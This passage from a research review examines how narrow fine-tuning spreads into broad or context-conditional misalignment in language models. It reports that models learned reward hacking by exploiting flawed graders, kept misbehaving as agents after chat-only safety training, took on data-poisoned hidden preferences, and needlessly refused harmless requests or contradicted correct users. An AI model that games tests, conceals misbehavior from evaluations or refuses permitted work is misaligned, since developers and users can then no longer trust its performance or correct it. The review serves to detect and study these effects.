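Narrow fine-tuning also changes how a model processes text unrelated to its training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 unrelated web texts before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens and used these averages to steer the fine-tuned model. When they steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling returns.

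They also gave such results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to guess what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the general subject or behavior in 91% of cases. Without the activation data, it succeeded in only 39%, even when it could send each model 50 prompts.

The researchers think the models overfit to something all the training examples share. If every example concerns finance, a model can reduce its error by shifting its activations toward finance on every input, much as the small linear model gave part of the weight to a feature present in every request. Removing the shift made models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, which supports this explanation. It also made two of the three models they tested better at predicting ordinary text. These models had learned false facts, not harmful behavior, so the result does not show that misalignment spreads for the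 same reason.

The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed in enough unrelated text, and broad training on conversations left few or none. A single subject or trait may therefore affect a model less in commercial training, where the data are much more varied, than in narrow fine-tuning experiments.

### Forecasts made before training

The methods described so far require a fine-tuned model. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast a dataset's side effects without training a model on it. They ran the original model on the training examples and averaged its last-token activations across them. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions.

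The researchers tested the method on datasets that make a model favor a target animal, person or place, although the text appears unrelated to that target. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in the data. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for its favorite.

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
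| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts were close for pandas and the United Kingdom, much too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York City. The model's preference for New York City fell after training, but it also fell, to 0.8%, after training on ordinary comparison data, so the drop probably had little to do with the hidden bias. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result, whereas someone making a real forecast would have to choose the strength without knowing the outcome. The method could still serve as a warning, since it takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning and needs few examples. With four of the 8,747 examples in the Reagan dataset, it forecast a rise to 15.6%.

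The method did less well at distinguishing harmful code from harmless code. In the same study, fine-tuning on insecure code raised Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe answers from 40.8% to 45.4%, while fine-tuning on secure code raised it to 47.9%. These results gave no sign that insecure code was the more harmful dataset. The method could not have shown such a difference anyway, because it forecast about 45% for both.

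Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which questions a model would answer badly after fine-tuning had made it misaligned, using its activations on those questions from before fine-tuning. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions. Developers could use such predictions to choose what to test, but not to determine whether a new dataset is dangerous. Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually increased as the error on the training data fell, which is consistent with models moving along a line as they learn more of the trait.

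Activations may also help predict whether adding harmless examples will prevent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a region of activations in two Qwen models that predicts this. Rewriting harmless examples to move their activations into that region substantially reduced misalignment, which is stronger evidence than a correlation alone.

### Results that change during pretraining

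Predictions also depend on the model a developer starts with. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a series of released OLMo3 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same insecure code and measured how likely it was to choose misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly from earlier to later checkpoints.

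The swings were also large in a test without fine-tuning. The researchers gave the models prompts with a series of sums whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the sequence. Both arithmetic and counting fitted the examples, so a model could follow either rule. OLMo3-32B answered the final sum correctly in 81% of cases after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

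Random noise is an unlikely explanation for the swings, because scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable over the same period. One more training step also hardly changed a checkpoint's answers, even at a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suspect that simple mechanisms compete with general ones for limited space in the network, and that recent training data can affect which prevails. In a small trial, they selected pretraining data that had earlier favored either counting or arithmetic, and the model then kept using the corresponding rule.

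The choice of checkpoint can matter even after further training. Wen and colleagues gave two checkpoints the same general training, including safety examples, and then attacked them by writing the beginning of a harmful answer for them to continue. The checkpoint taken after 4.5 trillion tokens resisted 53% of the attacks, and the one taken after 4.9 trillion resisted 21%. However, a checkpoint that does well on one test can do badly on another that seems similar, so it is hard to identify a checkpoint that is good in general.

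These results do not necessarily contradict the lines that Mukherjee and colleagues found. Their study started from finished chat models, and a line relates the rates in two domains without predicting how high either will be. But the study did not compare pretraining checkpoints, so it is unclear whether a line fitted to one version of a model would hold for the next.

### Disputes over measurement

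Some apparent properties of emergent misalignment may come from the way researchers construct their data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reported that 35 training steps on secure code almost completely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice and saw an even faster recovery. About 40 safe examples were enough to restore alignment, and the model stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again.

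Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so length and safety were confounded. When they made the answers similar in length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and renewed training on risky advice could make the model misaligned again. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used different data, so length may not explain their result, but claims of quick recovery now need to be checked with answers of similar length.

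According to *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, making the standard test questions longer also substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment. This seems to explain much of the disagreement over whether harmless data prevents misalignment. A remedy that works on short questions may therefore look better or worse in ordinary use, where prompts are often longer.

Different scoring methods also give very different results. Mukherjee and colleagues scored 547,156 answers about medicine and repairs in two ways. They found that 25.4% were unsafe by their own definition of unsafe advice, but only 4.3% were misaligned by the standard method for emergent misalignment, in which a language model rates alignment from 0 to 100 and scores below 30 count as misaligned. The two methods partly measure different things, since a careless answer about electrical wiring can be dangerous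 without showing hostility to people.

The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore measures eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on up to 3,202 items, leaving out any from the training domain. For each behavior they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

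If deception rises from 60% to 80%, for example, the shift is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Dividing by the largest possible increase makes behaviors with different starting rates easier to compare, but it can make a modest increase look large when the starting rate is high. Deception started between 46% and 70%, so its shifts need particularly careful interpretation.

They compared these results with the overall rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions that researchers commonly use. This rate correlated well with the average shift (0.84), but it often didn't show which behavior had changed. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of zero on the standard questions even though discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematical answers also gave a rate of zero, despite a shift of 0.31 in deception. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had similarly noticed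 that models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on incorrect advice more often gave users harmful recommendations.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be worse performance. Qwen3.8-27B may be unusually resistant, but the training method may also have suited it poorly. The researchers trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, and in 48 of the model's 64 layers they added none to the part that combines information from different tokens. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

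Despite these problems, there is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on harmless answers to the same prompts, and these models showed almost no shift. Vetter and colleagues had a similar result with medical, legal and security advice, where harmful versions led to misaligned answers in 17% to 35% of cases and harmless versions in less than 0.5%. Rao and colleagues reproduced the original effect, although they doubted the rapid recovery. The relationship between domains also seems fairly robust, since Mukherjee and colleagues found similar lines, and flatter ones for late layers, with each of three judging methods. The exact rates are much less reliable, and so are comparisons between studies that used different questions or judges.

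## Spread along context of use

A model can learn a trait in one setting and then show it only in similar settings. Besides its topic, a training prompt has a format, asks for a certain kind of work, and may come with tools or a standing instruction. Let A again be "the user makes a request", and let B be any of these properties. Researchers commonly test for emergent misalignment with short, general questions, which usually have A without B. A model that has learned the rule "A and B" passes such a test but can still misbehave when B is present. Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional misalignment" for misalignment that appears only when a prompt shares features with the harmful training examples.

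### Poisonous fish recipes

In one of their experiments, the harmful and harmless training examples differed in only one feature. The researchers had a language model write recipes for fish and seafood dishes, each with a dangerous ingredient such as oleander leaves, and normal recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. Then they asked the models eight general questions, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

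With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 1.4% of the time when asked about a seafood dinner party, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These are three selected questions, so 8.7% is not an average.

The normal recipes provide contrast that fine-tuning on a single kind of example lacks, but they leave two kinds of prompt open.

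| Prompt | Answer in training | Rule "sea" | Rule "sea and recipe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for a fish dish | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Recipe for another dish | normal | normal | normal |
| Question about a fishing trip | none | harmful | normal |
| Ordinary question | none | normal | normal |

GPT-4o seems to have sometimes followed the rule "sea". The harmful behavior had also broadened, since none of the recipes concerned ways to make money. GPT-4.1 separated the contexts less cleanly. Even with 10% poisonous recipes, it gave misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions.

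Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When 20% of the training recipes were poisonous, the model gave misaligned answers to 5.4% of ordinary questions. The rate rose to 17.8% when a sentence about the sea came before the question, and to 25.3% when the sentence was about cooking. The cooking result is surprising because most of the training recipes were harmless. Apparently, a prompt can bring out misaligned answers by resembling the harmful examples, even if it also resembles harmless ones.

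### Code as an output format

Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations in the training data, so the harmful and harmless examples differed in both topic and format. With only 20% insecure code, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from below 0.4% to 22.3% when a system prompt asked it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from at most 2.1% to 31.2%.

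Raising the share of insecure code in the training data from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the Python prompt by less than three percentage points. On some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, the researchers trained six models at each of three shares and found differences too large to be noise. Other coding contexts also increased misalignment, including a web application template and, to a lesser degree, a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

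The experiment does not work in every model. Mai and Kaczér saw almost no misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B after similar mixing, with or without a coding prompt. But insecure code alone had little effect on that model, so there was little misalignment for the harmless data to confine. Dubiński and colleagues reproduced their result in DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger open model.

A developer might instead try to repair a misaligned model by training it further on harmless data. The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless conversations. After 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 0.41% of its answers under the Python prompt were still misaligned. That was about ten times the rate without the prompt, and the original GPT-4o had a rate of zero. Even so, the later training had removed most of the effect.

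Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report more promising results for such repairs in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They used one kind of harmful data to make models misaligned, then trained them on various kinds of harmless data. Almost any harmless data brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of prompts, whatever the original harmful data. However, they did not add cues from the harmful data to these prompts, whereas the Python prompt includes such a cue, so the results are compatible.

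### Kinds of work

The task a prompt asks for may matter more than its topic or format. Askin and colleagues combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers for one combination at a time and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. It also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both can involve telling a user what to do.

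Some tasks offer more opportunity for harm than others. A question about a risky investment allows a plausible but dangerous answer, while a request to summarize a mathematical text leaves little room for one. To control for this, the researchers trained a small model on artificial sequences in which every task had two valid answers, one of them arbitrarily designated as misaligned. In this model too, changing the task reduced the spread more than changing the topic did.

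The difference between chatting and working as an agent is especially important because developers can do safety training on conversations and then release the model as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning in realistic coding environments. The models learned reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task) and became misaligned in other ways too. The researchers then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but on tests of agent work it remained at up to 70% of its earlier rate.

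MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment. The safety examples fit both "behave well in chat" and "behave well everywhere", but only "behave well in chat" also fits the earlier training, which rewarded bad behavior in coding environments. A model that behaves well in chat but not as an agent has therefore learned a rule that fits both stages of its training.

Behavior learned in agent work can also spread beyond it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in coding environments that allowed reward hacking. On new coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. Models that the researchers had first trained to follow a set of rules, including one never to game an evaluation, also learned to hack on coding tasks, with or without tools. But they hacked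 less than gpt-oss-20b on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by how often it used certain phrases. Their hacking therefore seems to depend more on whether a task involves code than on whether it involves tools.

Released models can also become less safe when they have tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models with tools committed violations on prompts they had refused in text-only chat. This fits the idea that safety training on conversations does not fully carry over to tool use, but it is not direct evidence, because tools also give a model more ways to cause harm.

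### Instructions in the training prompt

An instruction that makes the training examples harmless can still become the condition under which the trained behavior spreads. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the teaching control from the study of insecure code, but wrapped the test questions in a request like those in the training data. In it, the user claimed to be preparing materials for a class and said the answer was for legitimate purposes only.

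GPT-4.1 now gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, averaged over seven training runs, while GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapping, so the request alone did not cause the misalignment. A legitimate reason for the flawed code greatly reduces the spread of misalignment, but in some models it does not completely prevent it. The remaining misalignment is a problem for the simplest form of speaker inference.

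Inoculation prompting, which requests the unwanted behavior during training, can similarly leave that behavior dependent on context. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that the system prompt "You write secure code" could still elicit misalignment in a model trained this way on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that asking for a "maximally truth-seeking AI" could also elicit it, though the same prompt did not do so in the original GPT-4.1.

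An instruction can bring back a trained behavior even when it means the opposite of the training instruction. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on biographical facts about Hitler, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The models often claimed to be Hitler when a system prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character, though the rates varied greatly between training runs. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar behavior when the training instruction contained an invented word. The model often still gave misaligned answers when the instruction was negated, so it seems to have responded more to the word than to the meaning of the sentence.

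The instruction may not need to be related to the behavior. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) report that an arbitrary prompt can prevent a trait from generalizing if the prompt is the same throughout training and absent at test time. They call this conditionalization. One of their prompts was a fact about the rotation of Venus. In their experiment with insecure code, one irrelevant prompt substantially reduced emergent misalignment when the model was tested without that prompt.

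This result supports the view that a trait spreads partly because a narrow condition is hard to learn, but the effect is unreliable. When Riché and Warncke trained a model to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts made both traits generalize better. They also trained only one model for each result, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### A trigger without contrast

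In the mixing experiments, a model could learn the condition by comparing harmful examples with harmless ones. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) tested whether this contrast is necessary by fine-tuning three open models on harmful medical advice alone. Every prompt ended with an instruction to put the response between start and end tags, and every response did so.

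The models gave misaligned answers to between 0.0% and 1.0% of general questions without this instruction, and to between 12.2% and 22.8% with it. When Saxena added harmless medical examples that lacked the instruction to the training data, the results were nearly the same, at 0.2% to 0.5% without the instruction and 11.8% to 21.8% with it. A model can therefore learn a condition even when every training example satisfies it.

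The small linear model shows how this is possible. Suppose feature A is present in every request with size 1, and the trigger B has size 3 because it is conspicuous and always the same. As calculated earlier, B then contributes 0.9 to the score and A contributes 0.1. Without the trigger, the score drops to 0.1, even though no training example had a low target score. Harmless examples would lower it only slightly further, from 0.1 to zero. If B also had size 1, the score without it would be 0.5, and harmless examples would matter much more.

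This may explain why harmless data made a large difference to models trained on insecure code, where the prompts didn't all share such a fixed phrase. It also fits the weaker separation Saxena found with risky financial advice, where the rates were 6% to 16% without the trigger and 21% to 40% with it. He suggests that ideas such as risk and investment are so common in general knowledge that a model has trouble isolating the harmful advice.

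The learned trigger was broader than the exact wording used in training. Rephrasing the instruction about tags lowered Qwen's rate from 21.8% to 10% or 11%, still far above the rate without the instruction. In another experiment, every training prompt told the model to begin with "it looks like a duck". The misalignment rate was 17.5% with this phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck", which the model never saw in training.

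### Contrast in the right place

Harmless examples teach a model the intended condition only if they differ from the harmful ones in the right feature. Mai and Kaczér divide a prompt into the user's situation and the request. In a dataset of bad security advice, the situation and the request both concern security, while in ordinary harmless data neither does. A model can therefore distinguish the two kinds of example by the situation alone.

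To separate these features, the researchers put a sentence about the user's situation before an unrelated question. For example, a user mentions changing passwords at work and then asks how to make a quick buck. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice about security, law or medicine and added harmless examples equal to 20% of the dataset. With ordinary harmless examples, the model gave misaligned answers to only 1.9% to 5.6% of questions that lacked the extra sentence. The table shows the rates for questions that included it.

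| Harmless examples added | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with a situation from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with a situation from the harmful data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

In the last row, some harmless examples combined a situation from the harmful dataset with an ordinary request and a good answer. Adding this missing combination removed most of the unwanted spread. The models still gave bad answers to at least 92% of requests in the trained domain, so they had learned the behavior, but under the narrower rule. Examples with everyday situations had much of the same effect, which suggests that part of the original condition was that the user described any situation at all.

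Some of these misaligned answers are less broad than they seem. In most of the misaligned answers that remained in the last row, the model ignored the question and gave bad advice on the topic in the extra sentence. But on prompts that could not be read as requests for advice in the trained domain, the rate of misaligned answers with ordinary harmless examples was still 17% to 52%, so most of the effect in the first row is real.

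Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, also used contrast to narrow the condition the model learned. They inoculated most of their training data but paired a small set of clean examples with many different prompts, including ones that negated the inoculation instruction. The model then showed the unwanted behavior less often under prompts that did not request it. The benefit shrank considerably when some of the supposedly clean examples contained the unwanted behavior.

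Correct behavior can also spread to a context where it is wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on 1,000 examples that included sound advice to keep and share research data. They then asked the models about sensitive information, such as the data of a mobile app's users. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The advice was meant only for data suitable for sharing, but the models had partly learned to recommend keeping or sharing data in general.

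Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably fix this. Just 50 examples of good answers about private data returned the models to their original rates, but this fix requires a developer to know which combination is missing.

### Similarity inside the model

It would be easier to find dangerous prompts if researchers could predict which ones a model treats like its training prompts. Wording is an imperfect guide, since "You write secure code" has little in common with an instruction to be malicious. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared activations instead. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." For each system prompt t in a varied test set, they calculated

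similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ).

Here h(q, t) is the activation at the last token before the model answers question q, and μ is the average of such activations over the training examples, with their instruction included. The cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The researchers used different questions to measure how often each system prompt produced misaligned answers.

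The rank correlation between activation similarity and misalignment was 0.89 for the model with 7 billion weights and 0.77 for the one with 14 billion. For a standard measure of similarity between the prompts' texts, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. The difference was larger when the trained behavior was writing in capital letters, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 for activations and slightly negative ones for text.

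Kwon and colleagues chose the layer where activations predicted the behavior best, which somewhat favors their measure in the comparison. They also did not change the activations to see whether the behavior changed. Bakman and colleagues came closer to doing this. They found that questions about private data and research data had very similar activations before training. During fine-tuning, they subtracted the average activation for the test questions from the activations on the training prompts. In most cases this substantially reduced misalignment, which suggests that internal similarity helps cause the spread. But the models also fitted the training data somewhat less well, and weaker learning could account for part of the reduction.

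### Reading a clean test result

Good answers to ordinary questions are evidence against the rule "A", but the model could still have learned "A and B". Testing on a random sample of realistic prompts can miss this if the condition is rare. Suppose one conversation in a thousand contains a cue, and the model gives misaligned answers to 22.3% of those and to no others. The overall rate is then about one in 4,500. A test with 1,000 random conversations has an 80% chance of finding no misaligned answers, but a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 223 of them daily.

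Testing with the right cue makes such a problem much easier to detect. At the same 22.3% rate, 20 cued questions would produce at least one misaligned answer more than 99% of the time. Weak effects need larger samples even with the cue. At the 0.41% rate that remained after 10,000 harmless conversations, 100 answers under the Python prompt would include no misaligned ones about two-thirds of the time.

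Developers can take cues from their own training data, including its topics, formats, tasks, tools and instructions. They also need to give the same prompts to the original model, because some cues directly request bad behavior. But developers often do not know which of their examples are harmful. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could guess the relevant cues without that knowledge, and searching all possible prompts is impractical. The internal measure Kwon and colleagues used can rank prompts by risk, but it also requires knowing which training examples to compare them with.

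General safety tests may also miss a problem that is confined to one subject. Bakman and colleagues trained models on advice about research data. These models gave misaligned answers to less than 1% of the standard questions, even when they gave them to around 30% of questions about private data.

In agent tests, a low rate of harmful actions may only mean that a model rarely acts. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that Claude used no tools in 74% of interactions under a neutral prompt, compared with 7% for DeepSeek, and attributes Claude's better safety score mainly to this difference. The result could therefore change under a prompt that encourages tool use, and such prompts did make unsafe tool calls more common for five of the six models in the study.

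## Unintended features found in deployed models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted a feature or chose a narrow dataset, so they knew roughly where to look for its effects. A commercial model learns from many datasets collected for different purposes, and it can pick up an unintended feature without anyone noticing. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) examines how this happens in post-training, the training stages after pretraining. Developers assemble post-training data from chunks, such as a set of coding problems or a set of requests to refuse. Each chunk shows the model a behavior but rarely shows when not to use it. If the prompts in one chunk also share a style that is rare in the other chunks, the model may learn to produce the behavior whenever a prompt has that style.

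When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that 5+8=13 is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the question triggered a correction. Given a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 treated it as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

### Searching for misplaced behavior

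Murray and colleagues found such cases with SURF, a tool that works on commercial models because it only has to send prompts and read the answers. The person running it first writes a rubric that describes a behavior and when it is out of place, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right. SURF also needs a large pool of short descriptions of prompts, such as "the query is in Russian". The researchers took theirs from the training prompts of Tülu 3, an open model.

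In each round, SURF draws up to five descriptions at random, and a language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. It typically produces 360 prompts this way and sends them to the model under test. A second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100, where anything above 70 is a clear failure. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and gives each description a the weight

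w(a) = sum of the scores of all kept prompts that used description a.

The next round draws descriptions in proportion to these weights. Suppose the kept prompts are two about mathematics, scoring 90 and 80, and one in Russian, scoring 40. "Mathematics" then has a weight of 170 and "Russian" a weight of 40, so the next round draws "mathematics" about four times as often. A search runs for up to 20 rounds. Because each search tends to settle on a particular kind of prompt, the researchers usually ran 15 in parallel.

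Researchers searched for five behaviors in Tülu 3 and in models from late 2025. The table shows how many of the final 75 outputs for each model and behavior were failures.

| Behavior | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Ignoring distress or other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
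| Needless mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Contradicting a correct user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |

These percentages are shares of outputs that the search selected for being bad, so they are not rates in ordinary use. Haiku's 100% means that SURF could fill all 75 places with needless refusals. Even 15 searches of five rounds each generate 27,000 prompts, so a model that failed on only one in 300 would produce about 90 failures, enough to fill every place.

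The table also allows only rough comparisons between models. The descriptions came from Tülu 3's training prompts, which may have made its failures easier to find. Opus 4.5 judged the rebuttals, so Opus 4.5's low score for contradicting users could partly reflect leniency toward its own answers.

The failures recurred across rewordings and repeated runs. Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from nine of the searches in 20 ways each and collected 100 answers to every version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, except in the searches for needless mathematics. It fell sharply for Claude models when the researchers added the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for them, so people who use Claude with those prompts would see fewer such failures.

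### Tracing a failure to training examples

The researchers built a second tool, TURF, to find where a behavior came from, which SURF does not show. TURF requires the model's training data. They applied it to Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made from Meta's Llama 3.1, because Ai2 has published all of that data. TURF uses the roughly 940,000 examples from supervised fine-tuning.

A language model first writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each response. TURF then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups by meaning, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same property.

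When a model fails, TURF has one language model write descriptions of the faulty response without being told what is wrong with it. Another picks the descriptions that best account for the failure. TURF uses two models because a single judge given the rubric tended to write descriptions like "didn't follow instructions", which are useless for a search. For each chosen description, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses and counts how often each property appears in the corresponding prompts. The suspected trigger is whichever property of the failing prompt has the highest count.

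The count does not adjust for how common a property is, so a property found in half of all prompts would get about 500 hits by chance. This has little effect on a group of average size, which would get fewer than one hit by chance.

In one case, Tülu 3 answered a question about language with code because the question used formal words. "Highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" had 831 hits out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset.

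A small part of the training data can also teach a model an unintended feature. Tülu 3 learned who made it from only 220 training prompts, but it sometimes says that Ai2, its developer, made other companies' models too. It also refuses ordinary questions about the iPhone 13. A keyword search was enough to explain this, because it found several training examples in which the assistant refuses to give technical details of that phone. The model had learned to refuse questions that name the phone instead of requests for confidential information.

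### Changing the format of a question

Murray and colleagues also tested suspected triggers by adding them to questions without changing the problem. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. In the same dataset, 65% of the responses use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these responses, it makes up the library's output.

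Adding LaTeX to questions from another source raised the model's use of sympy by 50%. Accuracy fell because the model invented results that were often wrong. The behavior persisted through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even though that training rewarded correct answers.

In another test, the researchers gave 1,500 logical reasoning questions the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, with headings such as "Context:". Those tasks ask for answers like "yes" or "no", but the altered questions did not. Tülu 3 still used 70% fewer tokens, often answering in one word without any working, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. The new layout hardly affected Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, so it had not simply made the questions harder. A model's score on a benchmark can thus depend on whether the benchmark's format resembles one of the model's training datasets.

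Neither model size nor later training reliably removes these behaviors. Murray and colleagues found them in Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Preference training and reinforcement learning made some of the behaviors stronger and others weaker, and the researchers could not predict which would get stronger and which weaker.

### Retraining on different examples

Adding LaTeX to a question shows that LaTeX causes the behavior, but researchers have to change the training data and retrain the model to find out which examples are responsible.

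Murray and colleagues studied a case in which Tülu 3 rejected true statements about inventions. Its training data include about 11,000 prompts, called CoCoNot, that teach it to push back against users. About 250 of these ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response points out the mistake. A model could fit these examples by rejecting only questions with false premises or by rejecting all questions of this form. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 replied that he did not invent it.

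The researchers trained a series of models, varying the number of these rejections and the number of added questions about true inventions, answered correctly. Removing rejections or adding true cases made the models reject fewer true inventions. The true cases supply the missing combination, much as counterexamples did in the contests between text features. Leaving out all of CoCoNot also lowered the rate at which models rejected true inventions, so examples unrelated to inventions had contributed to the problem.

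All of the models still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, so the 250 examples, which make up less than 0.03% of the fine-tuning data, seem to have been largely unnecessary for this. These experiments did not repeat the full reinforcement learning stage, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a finished model.

Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". Its training data contain more than 100,000 examples of this pattern, and the phrase appears in the responses to 93% of prompts with parts numbered 1 and 2. Models trained without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. Models trained on a mixture of examples with and without the phrase used it at intermediate rates, so they had learned roughly how often to use it.

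Tülu 3's tendency to reject inventions also depended on context, somewhat like conditional misalignment. The model rejected true inventions less often when other exchanges came before the question, even when those exchanges were themselves rejections. Murray and colleagues suggest that it had learned the pattern only for short questions with nothing before them.

### Sentence patterns in place of subject matter

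A text's grammar can also become confounded with its topic. The main experiment in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, always had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The sentences stated only that two things were associated, so their wording did not reveal the topic. The table shows how often the models completed the facts correctly when the researchers changed the sentences.

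| Test sentence | 1 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Same pattern, key words replaced by antonyms | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Same meaning, new pattern | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Pattern of another kind of fact | 42% | 51% | 40% |

Reversing the meaning of the sentence made almost no difference to accuracy, while using a sentence pattern from another subject cut it by about half. The borrowed pattern seems to have steered the largest model toward the wrong subject, since that model handled new patterns well and unfamiliarity alone does not explain its drop. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% when random words filled the pattern, so the pattern alone was not enough for the models to answer reliably.

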